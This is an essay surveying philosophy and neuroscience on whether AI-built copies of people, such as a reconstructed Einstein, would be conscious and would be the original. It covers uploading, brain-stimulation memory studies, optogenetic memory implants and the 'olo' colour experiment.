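# Recreating Conscious Minds with AI: Would a Copy Have Our Experiences, and Would It Be Us?

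## What it means to reproduce a mind on purpose

Reproducing a mind on purpose means building a system that matches a chosen person, living or dead, or one that undergoes a chosen human experience. Writers usually call this mind uploading when it starts from a brain, and digital immortality or technological resurrection when it starts from whatever a dead person left behind. Programs that talk like a particular person already exist, but nobody has copied a human mind, so the literature contains far more argument than measurement.

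Suppose that a very capable future AI gathers everything it can find of Albert Einstein: his papers and letters, sound recordings and film, what his acquaintances wrote about him, and a sample of his DNA. It then builds a computer system that talks, reasons and reminisces as he did. When asked who it is, the system answers that it is Albert Einstein. The philosopher David Chalmers raised this case in *Mind Uploading* (2014) and gave two readings of it. The optimist thinks that Einstein has, in effect, woken from a long coma. The pessimist thinks that at best a copy of Einstein has survived.

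The system's own answer does not help anyone choose. Einstein would say that he was Einstein. So would a conscious stranger with Einstein's memories, quite sincerely, and so would a program with no inner life that had learned how Einstein talked. "The AI has brought Einstein back" is really five claims in one:

1. Enough information about Einstein's mind survives, or the AI can generate what is missing.
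2. A system built from that information is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system.
3. Its experiences are of the same kind as Einstein's.
4. It is Einstein, or it stands to him in whatever relation matters when people care about their own survival.
5. Somebody actually builds it.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. Chalmers, for instance, begins his discussion of identity with a *functional isomorph* of Einstein, a system whose parts affect one another in the same pattern as the parts of Einstein's brain did. He therefore assumes the claim about information, and anyone who doubts that letters and newsreels could determine the wiring of a brain would reject the argument before it reaches identity. Even someone who gives each claim a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, ends up with only about a 17% chance that all of them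 are true.

Not every purpose needs all five. Turchin and Chernyakov's *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead* distinguishes "immortality-for-others" from "immortality-for-self". A widow who wants to hear her husband's voice and jokes may settle for a system that behaves as she expects. Her husband, planning ahead, has little reason to want such a system unless it would be him.

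### Copies, and two meanings of "the same"

*Copy* is the neutral word for any system that someone makes to match a particular person. It implies nothing about whether the system is conscious or who it is.

An *imitation* is a copy that matches outward behaviour. A radio impressionist can sound recognisably like a politician without remembering the politician's childhood. A chatbot trained on a dead man's messages is a computer imitation. Turchin and Chernyakov classify chatbots as partial resurrection because they reconstruct behaviour but not internal states.

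An *emulation* is a computer model that reproduces the causal workings of a particular brain at some level of detail. Similarly, software can let a laptop run games from a 1980s console by reproducing what the console's chips did, operation by operation, so the game responds correctly even to moves no player tried on the old machine. It is still unknown how much detail a brain emulation would need, and this is much harder to work out than it is for a console.

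A *physical duplicate* is a body and brain with the same physical arrangement as the original but made of different matter. Philosophers usually imagine one made by a teletransporter, a machine that destroys a traveller while assembling a molecule-for-molecule duplicate from new matter. Chalmers points out that such a duplicate keeps the original's physical organisation, whereas an upload keeps only the functional organisation, in another material. *Functionalism* is the view that a mind depends on causal organisation and not on the material that carries it, so a functionalist will expect both the duplicate and a good enough upload to be conscious. Someone who thinks consciousness requires living tissue can accept that the duplicate is conscious but deny that the upload is.

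The word "same" can mean two things. Two prints of one photograph are *qualitatively identical*, meaning exactly alike, but they are still two prints, and spilling coffee on one leaves the other clean. *Numerical identity* is being one and the same thing. A print put in a drawer in 1990 is numerically identical to the faded print taken out today, although it no longer looks the same. Chalmers applies this distinction to people by imagining a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same organisation and, on Chalmers's view, the same conscious states, but is a different person, so Chalmers would still die if someone killed him and spared the twin.

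Turchin and Chernyakov distinguish *informational identity*, the similarity between two minds, from *observer identity*, which is whether my exact copy would be me. They treat the first as measurable and say that nobody can measure the second. They also describe cases where one occurs without the other. A man with total amnesia has lost most of the information that made up his mental life, yet few people would say he has become someone else. Many philosophers think that *psychological continuity*, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and character, makes someone the same person over time. Others think personal identity depends on the survival of the brain or the living organism.

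Experiences need a similar distinction, between kinds and occurrences. Coffee from the same tin may give someone the same *kind* of experience on Monday and Tuesday, but the two tastes are separate *occurrences* because they happen at different times. Two people drinking from one pot also have separate occurrences, even if the coffee tastes the same to both. "Would a copy have our experiences?" is therefore two questions, one about kinds and one about occurrences. A rebuilt Einstein might feel the kind of excitement that Einstein felt when an idea worked out, but this would be a new event, since Einstein's own moment of excitement happened once, in his life. Whether the new event belongs to the same person is the question about identity again, and likeness alone does not settle it.

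### Chalmers's types of uploading

Chalmers uses *uploading* for the migration of a mind from brain to computer, and he distinguishes several forms.

*Destructive uploading* destroys the original brain. In the version he describes, technicians freeze the brain and analyze it layer by layer, recording the positions and connections of neurons and other relevant components. They then load this record into a computer model that also simulates how neurons behave. Many people expect this form of uploading to become feasible first.

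*Gradual uploading* replaces the brain one neuron at a time. A tiny device attaches itself to a neuron and learns to simulate its behavior and connections. Once the simulation is good enough, the device replaces the neuron, perhaps using a radio link to an outside computer that does the processing. The process repeats until no original neurons remain. The opposite extreme is *instant uploading*, in which scanning and activation happen at once.

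*Nondestructive uploading* leaves the original brain intact. It would need something like today's functional brain imaging, but fine enough to record the activity of single neurons and synapses, and Chalmers saw no near-term prospect of such technology. Of the forms of uploading, this one causes the most trouble for theories of identity, because the original person and the copy, which may have a body or run on a server, are both candidates for being the person who was uploaded. Some philosophers treat it as *fission*, in which one person is followed by two or more equally good continuers.

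In *delayed uploading*, the upload is activated some time after the scan, possibly much later. Some people have a related hope for cryonics, the practice of storing bodies or brains at very low temperatures after death. A stored brain might one day be scanned, or might itself be revived.

*Reconstructive uploading*, the kind Einstein undergoes, works from records. Chalmers lists brain scans and other medical data, genetic material, audio and video, writings, and the testimony of people who knew the person. He thinks these records might be enough because human beings are built to a common plan, so a reconstructor who already knows how human minds work in general might need only a modest amount of information about a particular one. This is a conjecture about a superintelligence, and he doesn't estimate how far short the records might fall.

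These labels overlap because they describe different aspects of the process: how fast the transfer goes, what happens to the brain, when the upload starts running, and where the information comes from. A scan could spare the brain, be archived for a century, and then be combined with the subject's diaries in a reconstruction. Chalmers says that reconstruction from brain scans is close to ordinary uploading with a time lag. Reconstruction from diaries alone is very different from both in practice, because it uses no data from the brain itself. He still thinks much the same options about whether the person survives apply to it, provided the result is close to a functional isomorph.

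### What the AI would do

People who say that AI will bring back the dead may have any of three jobs in mind for it.

One way AI could help reproduce a mind is by reading a brain. Turchin and Chernyakov mention slicing a preserved brain and photographing the slices, or X-raying a frozen brain from many angles and using software to reconstruct its internal structure. This would require an enormous amount of data processing, but they note that it may not require a superintelligence with aims of its own. Used this way, AI is a tool for extracting information already in the tissue.

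Another approach is to infer a mind from the traces a person left. In *You Only Live Twice*, Turchin describes an AI that adjusts a general model of a human mind until it fits a dead person's data. He compares this with "sideloading", the novelist Greg Egan's idea of a model that learns by interacting with the living original, but a dead person cannot correct the model's mistakes. Turchin and Chernyakov describe two ways to infer the mind. The AI could predict the person's next actions from their earlier ones, much as the language model GPT-3 continues a text, or it could simulate the person's whole life history. Either way, some of the finished mind will come from the general model rather than the dead person. For example, if no one recorded what Einstein thought about on a particular afternoon in 1911, the AI will have to supply something plausible.

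The last job is deciding to recreate human minds, which an AI with goals of its own might do either for its own sake or to serve some other end. Turchin and Chernyakov's list of possible "resurrectors" includes a friendly superintelligence that brings everybody back because it judges this to be good, and an AI that recreates past people only to have an accurate simulation of its own past. In an account that Elon University reproduces, the roboticist Hans Moravec similarly predicted that machine intelligences with overwhelming processing power should be able to reconstruct human society. Chalmers doubts that our successors will want to rebuild everyone who ever lived, or even everyone of whom records remain, so he plans to keep writing about uploading in the hope that they will rebuild him "if only to prove me wrong".

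Better reading and inference improve the information about the original, which makes the copy's experiences more like the original's. A willing agent can build the copy, but the builder's skill doesn't make it conscious or make it Einstein. Turchin and Chernyakov think that a superintelligent AI might one day solve the problem of identity. People would then know whether the copy was Einstein, and they might learn that it wasn't.

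### From scattered dust to information

The project is older than computers. The Russian philosopher and librarian Nikolai Fedorov, who died in 1903, called on humanity to take up a "common task", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov (1829—1903)* describes as the universal physical resurrection of the dead through future science and technology. What was new was the active role he gave to people, a difference that Russian marks with a single letter. As Dobieszewski explains in *Nikolai Fyodorov* (2012), *voskresenie* is the resurrection that God brings about for people, while *voskreshenie* is the active raising of the dead, in which God works through people. Chepurin and Dubilet (2023), in *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons*, stress that Fedorov saw resurrection as a debt the living collectively owed to the dead, rather than something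 to believe in or hope for.

Fedorov wanted to resurrect the dead from their original matter. In passages quoted in translation by Prisco (2015), in *Technological Resurrection Concepts From Fedorov to Quantum Archeology*, he calls for control over molecules and atoms, so as to gather up what had dispersed and "reconstitute the bodies of the fathers". Since some of the particles might have drifted across the solar system, the work would have to extend into space. Recovering the old particles largely avoids the worry about duplicates made of new matter, but it is hopeless in practice. According to Semenova (2005), in *Fëdorov, Nikolai Fëdorovich (1829–1903)*, Fedorov also prized museums and libraries as centres of human memory, but he saw culture as only an "imaginary" raising of the dead.

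By the late 1980s, the raw material for reproducing a mind had become information. Moravec set out his ideas in the book *Mind Children*, which he adapted as the article *After Life* (Moravec, 1989). The New Atlantis quotes a retelling in which he imagined a supercomputer recovering Isaac Newton from an edition of the *Principia* and whatever faint disturbances Newton's speech had left in the air. This is similar to the Einstein case, but the records are much worse.

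The physicist Frank Tipler went further in *The Omega Point as Eschaton* (1989), defining a person as a computer program that can pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough to be taken for a human. He argued that a sufficiently perfect simulation of a living being would itself be alive. In his view, computing power would grow without limit as the universe collapsed, so life in the far future could simulate the dead from the traces of their lives or, if no traces remained, by simulating every possible human. If a person is a program, then running the program again is enough to settle three separate claims, that the copy is conscious, that it has the right experiences and that it is the right person. The philosopher Antony Flew had already objected that no replica, however perfect, could be the same person as its original. Tipler replied that science treats physically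 indistinguishable systems as the same. The photographic prints are a problem for that reply because they match exactly but are still two separate objects.

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), the longer paper from which *Mind Uploading* comes, is mainly concerned with living people. Chalmers saw four possible futures for humans in a world with superintelligent machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority or integration. Integration meant becoming superintelligent too, which in the long run would probably mean leaving the biological brain behind by uploading. Reconstruction from records was a last resort for people who had died without preserving their brains. Chalmers also separated two questions that Tipler had combined, "Will the upload be conscious?" and "Will it be me?" He leaned towards yes on the first and was unsure about the second.

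Turchin and Chernyakov catalogued the known proposals, roughly from the technically simplest, such as cryonics, to schemes that need a galaxy-sized computer or new physics. Some of those schemes depend on *measure*, which in theories of many worlds or a very large universe is the share of reality in which a given person or experience occurs. Turchin and Chernyakov noted that more advanced methods are more likely to work if used, but less likely ever to be used. Weighing the two, they ranked cryonics first, because it assumes least about minds and future technology, and reconstruction from traces second. Their ranking assumes, without a defense, that if a computer repeats the computations in a person's brain, the same subjective experience will appear.

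## Producing a chosen experience

Researchers have partly succeeded in producing one chosen experience in someone who already has a working brain. This is a much smaller job than rebuilding Einstein, which would mean producing a whole mental life in a new system.

The reason to expect it to work is a principle called *supervenience*. Experience supervenes on the physical if there can be no difference in experience without a physical difference, just as two screens with exactly the same pixels lit cannot show different pictures. If experience does supervene on the physical, then whenever the physical state behind Monday's taste of coffee recurs, the same kind of taste does too. Anyone who could recreate that state could recreate the kind of experience, even without any coffee.

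Under supervenience, different physical states might still produce the same experience, just as a picture can look the same after one pixel fails. Supervenience also doesn't settle how much of the world the relevant physical state includes. *Relativistic Implications for Physical Copies of Conscious States* (Knight, 2020) mentions candidates ranging from certain neural connections, through the whole brain and body, to the entire universe. If it were the entire universe, supervenience would be true but useless for producing a chosen experience. Supervenience is also weaker than functionalism. It supports repeating an experience in the same brain or in a physical duplicate, but leaves open whether a computer, which differs physically from a brain, could have experiences at all.

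### Memories from an electrode

*Brain stimulation and elicited memories* (Sjöberg, 2022) describes an operation that the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield performed in Montreal in 1934 on a 14-year-old girl with epilepsy, known as J. V. She stayed awake so that she could describe what she felt. Penfield used an electrode to set off the frightening, dreamlike sensation that came before her seizures, as he had intended. But when he moved the electrode along the superior temporal gyrus, a ridge on the side of the brain, she cried out that a crowd of people was shouting at her. When he asked who they were, she said she could hear her mother and brothers.

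Penfield later found similar responses in other patients. The experiences stopped when he stopped the current and came back when he restarted it, according to the history *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands*. He concluded that the brain keeps a permanent record of the stream of consciousness and that his electrode had played back part of it, like a film with a soundtrack. If he was right, bringing back a past experience would mainly require finding the right spot to stimulate.

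Later evidence does not fit the film theory well. Only about 8% of patients who undergo this kind of stimulation report memories, according to Penfield's own 1963 survey, cited in *Explaining How Brain Stimulation Can Evoke Memories* (Jacobs, Lega and Anderson, 2012). *Memory scrutinized through electrical brain stimulation* (Curot, Busigny and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 80 years of cases and found that most of the evoked memories had little detail and few were of particular events. Stimulating the rhinal cortex mostly brought up general knowledge about the patient's own life, and only stimulating the hippocampus brought up specific episodes. Surgeons can therefore influence the type of memory by choosing the site, but they have very little control over which memory comes up.

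Even the type of experience is hard to produce reliably. *Optimal deep brain stimulation sites and networks for stimulation of the fornix* covers 39 people with Alzheimer's disease who had electrodes near the fornix, a bundle of fibres connected to the hippocampus. Of 2,054 test stimulations, 66 produced flashbacks. Patients also often feel something unrelated to memory. In *Direct cortical stimulation–evoked symptoms in the human temporal pole*, stimulation produced a symptom in 33 of 50 patients, and 17 of those 33 recognised it as at least partly one of their usual symptoms.

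The evoked memories may not be memories either. The psychologist Ulric Neisser argued in 1967 that they were "synthetic constructions", like dreams, and Sjöberg defends a modern version of this view. On his account, people have to infer where a mental image came from, and they sometimes get it wrong. J. V.'s electrode was next to the part of the brain that handles sound. It may have given her a vague impression of voices, which she interpreted as her family when her surgeon questioned her.

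Some controlled experiments support Sjöberg. In one that he describes, Fried and colleagues showed patients faces and lines, then asked them to pick out what they had seen. Stimulating the superior temporal gyrus during the test made patients more likely to "remember" items they had not been shown. The evidence from Alzheimer's patients is harder to interpret. Deeb and colleagues evoked flashbacks in 20 of 42 patients, and one man's became more specific as the voltage increased. At 7 volts he was helping someone look for something on his property, and at 10 volts it was night, around Halloween. Penfield's followers could take this as a memory becoming clearer, but one would also expect a brain making things up to add detail, and the treatment produced no stable improvement in the group's cognitive test scores. Nobody had a recording of the original events, so Sjöberg thinks the existing cases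 cannot settle whether the evoked experiences are real memories.

Whichever side is right, the current produced an experience. The dispute matters to anyone who wants to bring back a *particular past* experience, because a patient's conviction that the experience matches the original is poor evidence that it does.

Jacobs and colleagues compared an evoked memory with ordinary remembering at the same spot in the brain. Their patient, a man in his thirties with epilepsy, had electrodes in place for four weeks. When the researchers stimulated one site on the underside of his left temporal lobe, he began remembering high school and asked, "Why is this suddenly popping in my head?" Stimulating the site two weeks later evoked high-school memories again. With the stimulation off, the team then asked him 32 questions, ten times each, some about his high school and some about other people and places.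 Activity differed significantly between the two kinds of question at only one electrode, the one that had evoked the memories. Neurons there were less active when he thought about high school. Since this kind of stimulation temporarily inhibits neurons, Jacobs and colleagues suggest that the current had partly imitated the brain's normal state for high-school memories. This is roughly what we would expect if experience supervenes on brain states, though the evidence comes from one patient and the match between the two states was crude.

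### Implanted memories in mice

Researchers have much finer control in mice, because they can genetically alter chosen neurons to respond to light. In *Memory formation in the absence of experience*, Vetere, Tran and colleagues (2019) used this technique, called optogenetics, to give mice a memory of something that had never happened to them.

The researchers first replaced a smell with light. Each type of odour receptor in a mouse's nose signals to its own small cluster of nerve endings in the brain, called a glomerulus. The researchers shone light on a glomerulus that responds to acetophenone, which smells of cherry blossom, and gave the mice a foot shock at the same time. Scientific American's *A Successful Artificial Memory Has Been Created* reports that after ten pairings, the mice avoided the real odour. The researchers then replaced the shock as well, by stimulating nerve fibres running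 into the ventral tegmental area, a region involved in reward and aversion. Stimulating one set of fibres made the mice later avoid the odour, and stimulating another made them seek it out, although they had never smelled it before.

Several checks suggest that this worked like ordinary learning. The two stimulations had to coincide, the mice reacted specifically to that odour, and the artificial memory relied on the basolateral amygdala, which real memories of this kind also need. In *Fat sensory cues in early life program central response to food*, another group got a similar result with food as the reward. After they paired a sugar-coated pellet with light on a glomerulus that responds to acetophenone, their mice came to prefer that odour. Mice without the light-sensitive protein showed no preference.

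How closely the artificial activity resembles natural activity also seems to matter. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* compares two ways of making a mouse fear a place where nothing bad had happened. In the older method, a drug reactivated labelled cells across much of the brain for minutes or hours. The mice later showed the memory only when the drug was reactivating those cells and they were in the place where they had been shocked. Light aimed at a single region, with millisecond timing, worked better, perhaps because it came closer to the brain's natural pattern.

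"Memory" in these experiments means a change in what an animal does. The mice learned to link a smell with something good or bad, which is very different from remembering an afternoon. The phrase "absence of experience" in the title may also mislead. The animals were exposed to no odour or shock, but if the light worked as intended, they probably smelled something and felt something unpleasant during training. If so, the researchers produced a chosen experience before any memory formed, although mice cannot confirm this by reporting what they felt.

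### A colour that no natural light produces

In 2025, five people described a colour that ordinary light cannot produce. The human retina has three types of colour-sensitive cone cell, called L, M and S because they respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths. The range of wavelengths that activates M cones overlaps entirely with the ranges of the other two, so any light that activates an M cone also activates nearby L or S cones. In normal life, the brain therefore never receives a signal from M cones alone.

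Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, tried to send that signal by aiming light at individual cones. They mapped between 1,000 and 2,000 cones in each person's retina and identified the type of each. Then they tracked the eye's constant small movements with infrared light while a laser delivered about 100,000 tiny doses of visible light per second to chosen cones. The subjects saw a small square, about as wide as a little finger at arm's length, slightly to one side of where they were looking. When the laser targeted only M cones, the square was a blue-green more saturated than any they had seen, which the researchers named "olo".

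To measure the colour, subjects adjusted a second square, which alternated with the first in the same place, until the two looked the same. The five subjects made 222 matches across all the colours tested. The closest ordinary colours to olo were pure teal laser lights with wavelengths between 501 and 512 nanometres, and even these were too pale. Subjects could match them only by adding white to olo, which means that olo lies outside the range of natural colours. They rated olo's saturation 4 out of 4, against an average of 2.9 for the pure teals.

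As a control, the researchers shifted every dose on random trials so that it landed two cones away from its target. The laser light was otherwise the same, but subjects saw its ordinary colour instead of the new one. In another test, subjects had to tell which way a red line was pointing on an olo background. They did this reliably when the aim was accurate and could only guess when it was off.

Nobody has yet seen what pure M activation looks like. Fong and colleagues estimate that the target cell absorbed only a third of the light that cones captured, and its neighbours absorbed the rest. Their work also shows that recreating the state requires signals that change over time. If each cone receives an unchanging signal, the colour fades from view in under ten seconds, so the equipment had to reproduce the flicker that eye movements normally cause. A single cell's activity also doesn't determine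 the colour a person sees. According to *It's not easy seeing green*, tiny spots of the same light, each about the size of one cone, appear in widely varying hues against a dark background, because perceived colour depends on comparisons between cones.

Olo is the best example so far of producing a chosen experience. The researchers chose a pattern of cell activity and correctly predicted that it would produce a colour beyond the natural range. But they relied on the subject's visual system to turn that pattern into an experience of colour. Similarly, a current of a few milliamps contains no information about anyone's high school, so all of that information came from the patient's brain. These experiments changed what already conscious brains experienced. None of them produced experience without a brain, so they are no evidence that anyone could.

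These experiments show that changing the brain changes experience, but that does not prove supervenience either, because someone who believes in a soul that receives signals from the brain would expect the same result. A researcher would need two identical brain states to test supervenience directly, and nobody has ever had them.

### Can a conscious state be repeated exactly?

Some physicists doubt that a mind could ever be copied exactly. Under the no-cloning theorem, a result in quantum mechanics, no process can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. To see why, suppose a machine could copy any state, so that it turned state A into two As, written AA, and state B into BB. A quantum system can also be in a superposition of A and B, written A + B (leaving out the numbers that set the proportions). Quantum mechanics is linear, so the machine must treat each part of a superposition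 as it would treat that part alone, and it turns A + B into AA + BB. But two true copies of A + B would be (A + B)(A + B), which multiplies out to AA + AB + BA + BB. The results differ, so the machine cannot exist.

The theorem does not forbid copying ordinary digital data or a state that someone already knows how to prepare. It is a problem for copying minds only if something that matters about a mind depends on quantum details that nobody can read out without disturbing them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes this possibility seriously. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he asks whether quantum mechanics puts interesting limits on how well an outsider could scan, copy and predict a human brain. He thinks both answers are consistent with known physics and biology, and that nobody yet knows which is right. He also separates simulating one particular brain from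 simulating some brain-like thing that can hold a conversation. Quantum limits might rule out the first but not the second.

Aaronson is mainly interested in free will. He explores the idea that people are free in the sense that no outsider could predict a person's choices, even by giving accurate probabilities, without destroying the person. If that were so, it would be impossible to make a copy precise enough to predict the original's choices. In a passage that Knight quotes, Aaronson also applies the idea to identity. He suggests that no-cloning could make a person impossible to copy, but only if duplicating someone's "subjective identity" required detail down to the quantum level. Aaronson says he remains sceptical of the larger picture.

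There is good reason to doubt that a copy would need so much detail, because brains are noisy. The channels that carry electrical signals in neurons open and close partly at random, synapses often fail to pass on a signal, and the body is always replacing the molecules involved. Yet coffee tastes the same when a few thousand synapses misfire. If a kind of experience required one exact quantum state, it could hardly last a second in a living brain, let alone recur days later. A copy would only need to be accurate to within the variation that already occurs in a brain without changing the experience. Knight similarly allows that any of a large set of physical states might produce the same conscious state.

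This reply is strongest when applied to kinds of experience. A defender of Aaronson's idea could still say that a person's own random fluctuations are part of the history of one continuous brain, which a copy doesn't share. The reply also doesn't show that a *rough* copy would be good enough, because tolerating small random errors is different from tolerating the loss of, say, every tenth type of synapse.

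Knight has another argument, which doesn't depend on quantum details at all. He tries to show that copying conscious states would contradict Einstein's special theory of relativity. He starts from a stronger form of supervenience than the usual one, in which the right physical state produces a certain conscious state *of a certain person*, and whatever conscious state it develops into belongs to that person too. The argument then goes like this:

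1. Technicians record the state of Alice's brain and destroy the original. They build two copies so far apart that not even light could travel from one to the other during the experiment. According to relativity, there is then no absolute fact about which copy came first.
2. By Knight's assumption, each copy is Alice, because each has the physical state that is enough to produce her.
3. Random events soon make the copies differ. One Alice sees a red light, for instance, and the other a green one.
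4. What does Alice experience? It can't be nothing, because either copy would have been enough on its own and neither can affect the other.
5. It can't be both, because her experience in one place would then depend on events in the other, and no influence could have crossed the gap.
6. It can't be just one, because nothing could pick the winner. Neither copy came first in any absolute sense, and no signal could tell the other to stay unconscious.

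Knight concludes that such copies are impossible. He adds a version in which technicians make one copy tomorrow and another in a century. If Alice experiences both lives, what she feels tomorrow depends partly on events a hundred years later. If she experiences only one, whether she wakes up tomorrow depends on whether somebody builds the later copy. Either way, the future would affect the past. Since anyone can copy software or restart it from an earlier point, Knight infers that no program could be conscious.

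The noise reply doesn't answer this argument. Knight needs copies only good enough to be Alice, and noise helps his case by making them diverge. The weak point is step 5, where "both" is ambiguous. It might mean that a single subject sees red and green together, and relativity would be a problem for that. Or it might mean only that a woman in one place sees red while a woman in another sees green, each with Alice's memories, which doesn't require anything to travel between them. Knight rules out the second reading because he assumes that a conscious state can belong to only one person and that this person continues in each copy. Without that assumption, there is no contradiction.

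Knight replies that if no physical fact establishes that a copy is Alice, then her conscious states can't be copied, so his conclusion holds either way. But this reply concerns only who has the experience. The copies could still have experiences of exactly the same kind as hers, and a computer program could still be conscious in many places at once, with a different subject in each. At most, Knight has given a reason to think that a copy would not be Alice, which doesn't show that no program is conscious.

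### Checking whether two experiences match

Suppose that kinds of experience can recur. Someone who paid for a particular experience would want to know whether they got it. The colour-matching experiment, in which one person compares two squares a moment apart using the same patch of retina, is close to the best available check. It works because the same person has both experiences.

The check is much weaker between subjects. Everyone who compared olo with pure teal light agreed that olo was more saturated, but this is agreement about how colours relate to one another. Philosophers have long imagined a person whose colours are swapped, so that ripe tomatoes give her the kind of experience that grass gives everyone else. She learned the word "red" from tomatoes, as other children do, so she uses it correctly and might make all the same matches. Fong and colleagues' subjects called olo "teal",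 "green" and "green, a little blue". They may have had different experiences or just different habits of naming, and we cannot tell which from the matching data.

More data would narrow the possibilities. Human colour experience is asymmetrical. For example, the strongest yellows look light and the strongest blues look dark. A person with those two swapped would probably answer differently from other people when asked which colours looked brightest or most alike. If two people agreed on thousands of such judgements, many kinds of mismatch would become implausible. Their experiences could still differ in a way that left every comparison unchanged, and a machine could learn to give the same answers without having any visual experience.

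Comparing brains directly doesn't avoid the problem. If supervenience is true, two subjects in the same relevant physical state have the same kind of experience, but no two brains are wired alike. Fong and colleagues had to map each person's cones separately, and nobody would expect an electrode in the same place in another man's brain to bring back the first man's high school. Researchers would have to decide which physical differences matter to experience, and the main way to test their decision would be to ask people what they felt. For a copy made of different material, the comparison fails from the start because its physical state is different throughout.

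When the original is dead, only the copy can answer questions. It might sip some coffee and report that the coffee tastes just as it used to. But its builders also supplied its memory of how coffee used to taste, and if they got the taste and the memory wrong in the same way, the copy would not notice. Sjöberg warns that without an independent record, no validated method can reliably tell a patient's accurate account of a memory from a constructed one, and the same applies to a copy. Someone who hoped to be copied could leave a better record than Einstein did, with years of colour matches, ratings of which tastes and sounds seem alike, and recordings of brain activity made at the same time. A copy that reproduced all of it would at least draw the same distinctions among its experiences as the original had, if it had any experiences.

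## Whether an artificial copy would be conscious

No instrument can detect consciousness, so we couldn't measure whether a rebuilt Einstein felt anything. The best-known argument that a good enough copy would be conscious avoids this problem by starting with someone who is certainly conscious and turning that person into a machine in small steps. The fullest version is in Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). *Qualia* are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the throb of a headache.

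### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game with a headache, surrounded by shouting fans and watching players in bright red and yellow. As in gradual uploading, surgeons replace his neurons one at a time, here with silicon chips that respond to every incoming signal exactly as the neurons did, until his whole brain is silicon. The argument goes like this:

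1. A chip can do a neuron's job, giving the same outputs for the same inputs.
2. If every chip does this, Chalmers behaves exactly as he would have without the surgery, and the pattern of causes and effects in his brain stays the same too.
3. As the chips take over, his consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade gradually or remain.
4. It would not vanish suddenly.
5. It would not fade.
6. So it remains, and the all-silicon brain is conscious.

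If consciousness vanished suddenly as chips replaced neurons, a single neuron would make the difference between vividly experiencing a basketball game and experiencing nothing. Surgeons could switch the patient's experience on and off by swapping that neuron and its chip back and forth. If they replaced the neuron in pieces, a few molecules would make the same difference. Chalmers points out that no known fundamental law of nature has jumps like this, and that any place for the jump, such as 50% silicon or 75%, would be arbitrary.

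Chalmers illustrates the problem with fading by imagining a man, Joe, who is about halfway through the process. Joe sees the red uniforms as a tepid pink, hears the crowd as a distant rumble and feels only a twinge of headache. But his brain still works just as it would have with all its neurons, so he raves about the bright uniforms and complains about the noise. If judging is something the brain does, he also judges that the uniforms look bright. Joe is awake, rational and conscious, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he feels. People who are falling asleep, by contrast, lose abilities along with experiences, and they don't usually insist that they are wide awake. Chalmers thinks that rational people who are paying attention can generally tell what their experiences are like, and he sees no reason to think that silicon would change this.

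The philosopher John Searle suggested that a patient whose neurons were being replaced with chips might know what was happening. He would want to cry out that he was going blind, but would hear his own voice calmly saying that he saw a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could account for this panic, because the remaining neurons are behaving as they normally would and the chips are doing what the replaced neurons would have done. The patient could panic only if his thoughts no longer depended on what was happening in his brain.

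Chalmers presents this as an argument about plausibility, not a proof. Joe is conceivable, but anyone who denies that the silicon brain is conscious has to accept either Joe or the sudden blackout. Accepting the argument also has a strange consequence. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined organising the population of China so that people passed signals to one another as neurons do, and had found it absurd that the result would have a mind. Chalmers's surgeons could replace neurons with tiny people instead of chips, and every step of the argument would still apply. Chalmers accepts that this system would be conscious, and says it is just as strange that a mass of neurons is conscious.

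### Would the experiences be of the same kind?

Even if the argument so far is right, the silicon brain might see blue where the original saw red. Someone halfway through that change might see purple, but he would not be wrong about his own experience in the way Joe is, since his colours would still be vivid and distinct. Chalmers therefore adds a second thought experiment, "dancing qualia".

Suppose the all-silicon brain does see blue, and the surgery has ten stages, each replacing a tenth of the brain. Red and blue are too different to be linked by ten unnoticeable changes, so at least one stage must change the colour noticeably. Now suppose that, when a person reaches that stage, surgeons leave his neurons in place, install the silicon circuit beside them as a backup, and add a switch that puts either the neurons or the backup in charge. He stares at a red apple while someone flips the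 switch back and forth. His experience jumps from one colour to another and back, but he notices nothing and can't even be startled, because both circuits have the same effects on the rest of his brain.

Chalmers finds this harder to believe than Joe's case. If it could happen, it might be happening to everyone now, because the brain constantly replaces its molecules while its parts keep doing the same jobs. He concludes that any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious brain has the same kind of experiences, a principle he calls *organizational invariance*. The principle would settle whether a copy's experiences match the original's, which comparing their reports cannot do. If an emulation reproduced Einstein's brain closely enough, coffee would taste the same to it as it did to him, even if nobody could check.

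Chalmers lists some loopholes in the principle. Experiences might differ only slightly, like neighbouring shades of dark red, or only at the edges of vision, where the person isn't attending. The argument also doesn't easily apply to a copy that runs much faster or slower than a brain, because a circuit from one wouldn't work in the other. And the surgeons can't switch half the brain at once, because they might then create a new person, who would have no earlier colour to compare. Actually flipping the switch wouldn't show whether the experience changes, because both circuits would lead the subject to report a constant red.

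### Objections from biology

*Biological naturalism* is the view that consciousness depends on properties of living things. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel distinguishes two versions of it. The first is that a computer will never do everything a conscious brain does, because some of the brain's abilities depend on fine biological details. This contradicts the premise that chips can do the job of neurons. The second is that chips might do that job well enough for a computer to match the brain's abilities, but the computer would still feel nothing.

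Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, argues for the first. He thinks the idea of a "perfect" replacement makes little sense once we consider timing. A chip might fire a millisecond late, or slightly out of step with another part of the brain. These differences can matter because brains seem to combine spikes sent between individual neurons with slower electrical oscillations, which spread across large areas and make spikes more or less likely. A neuron that fires a moment later may join a different group of cells. Replacing neurons would therefore change a person's behaviour, at first by milliseconds or millimetres, and Godfrey-Smith sees no reason to assume that experience would stay the same.

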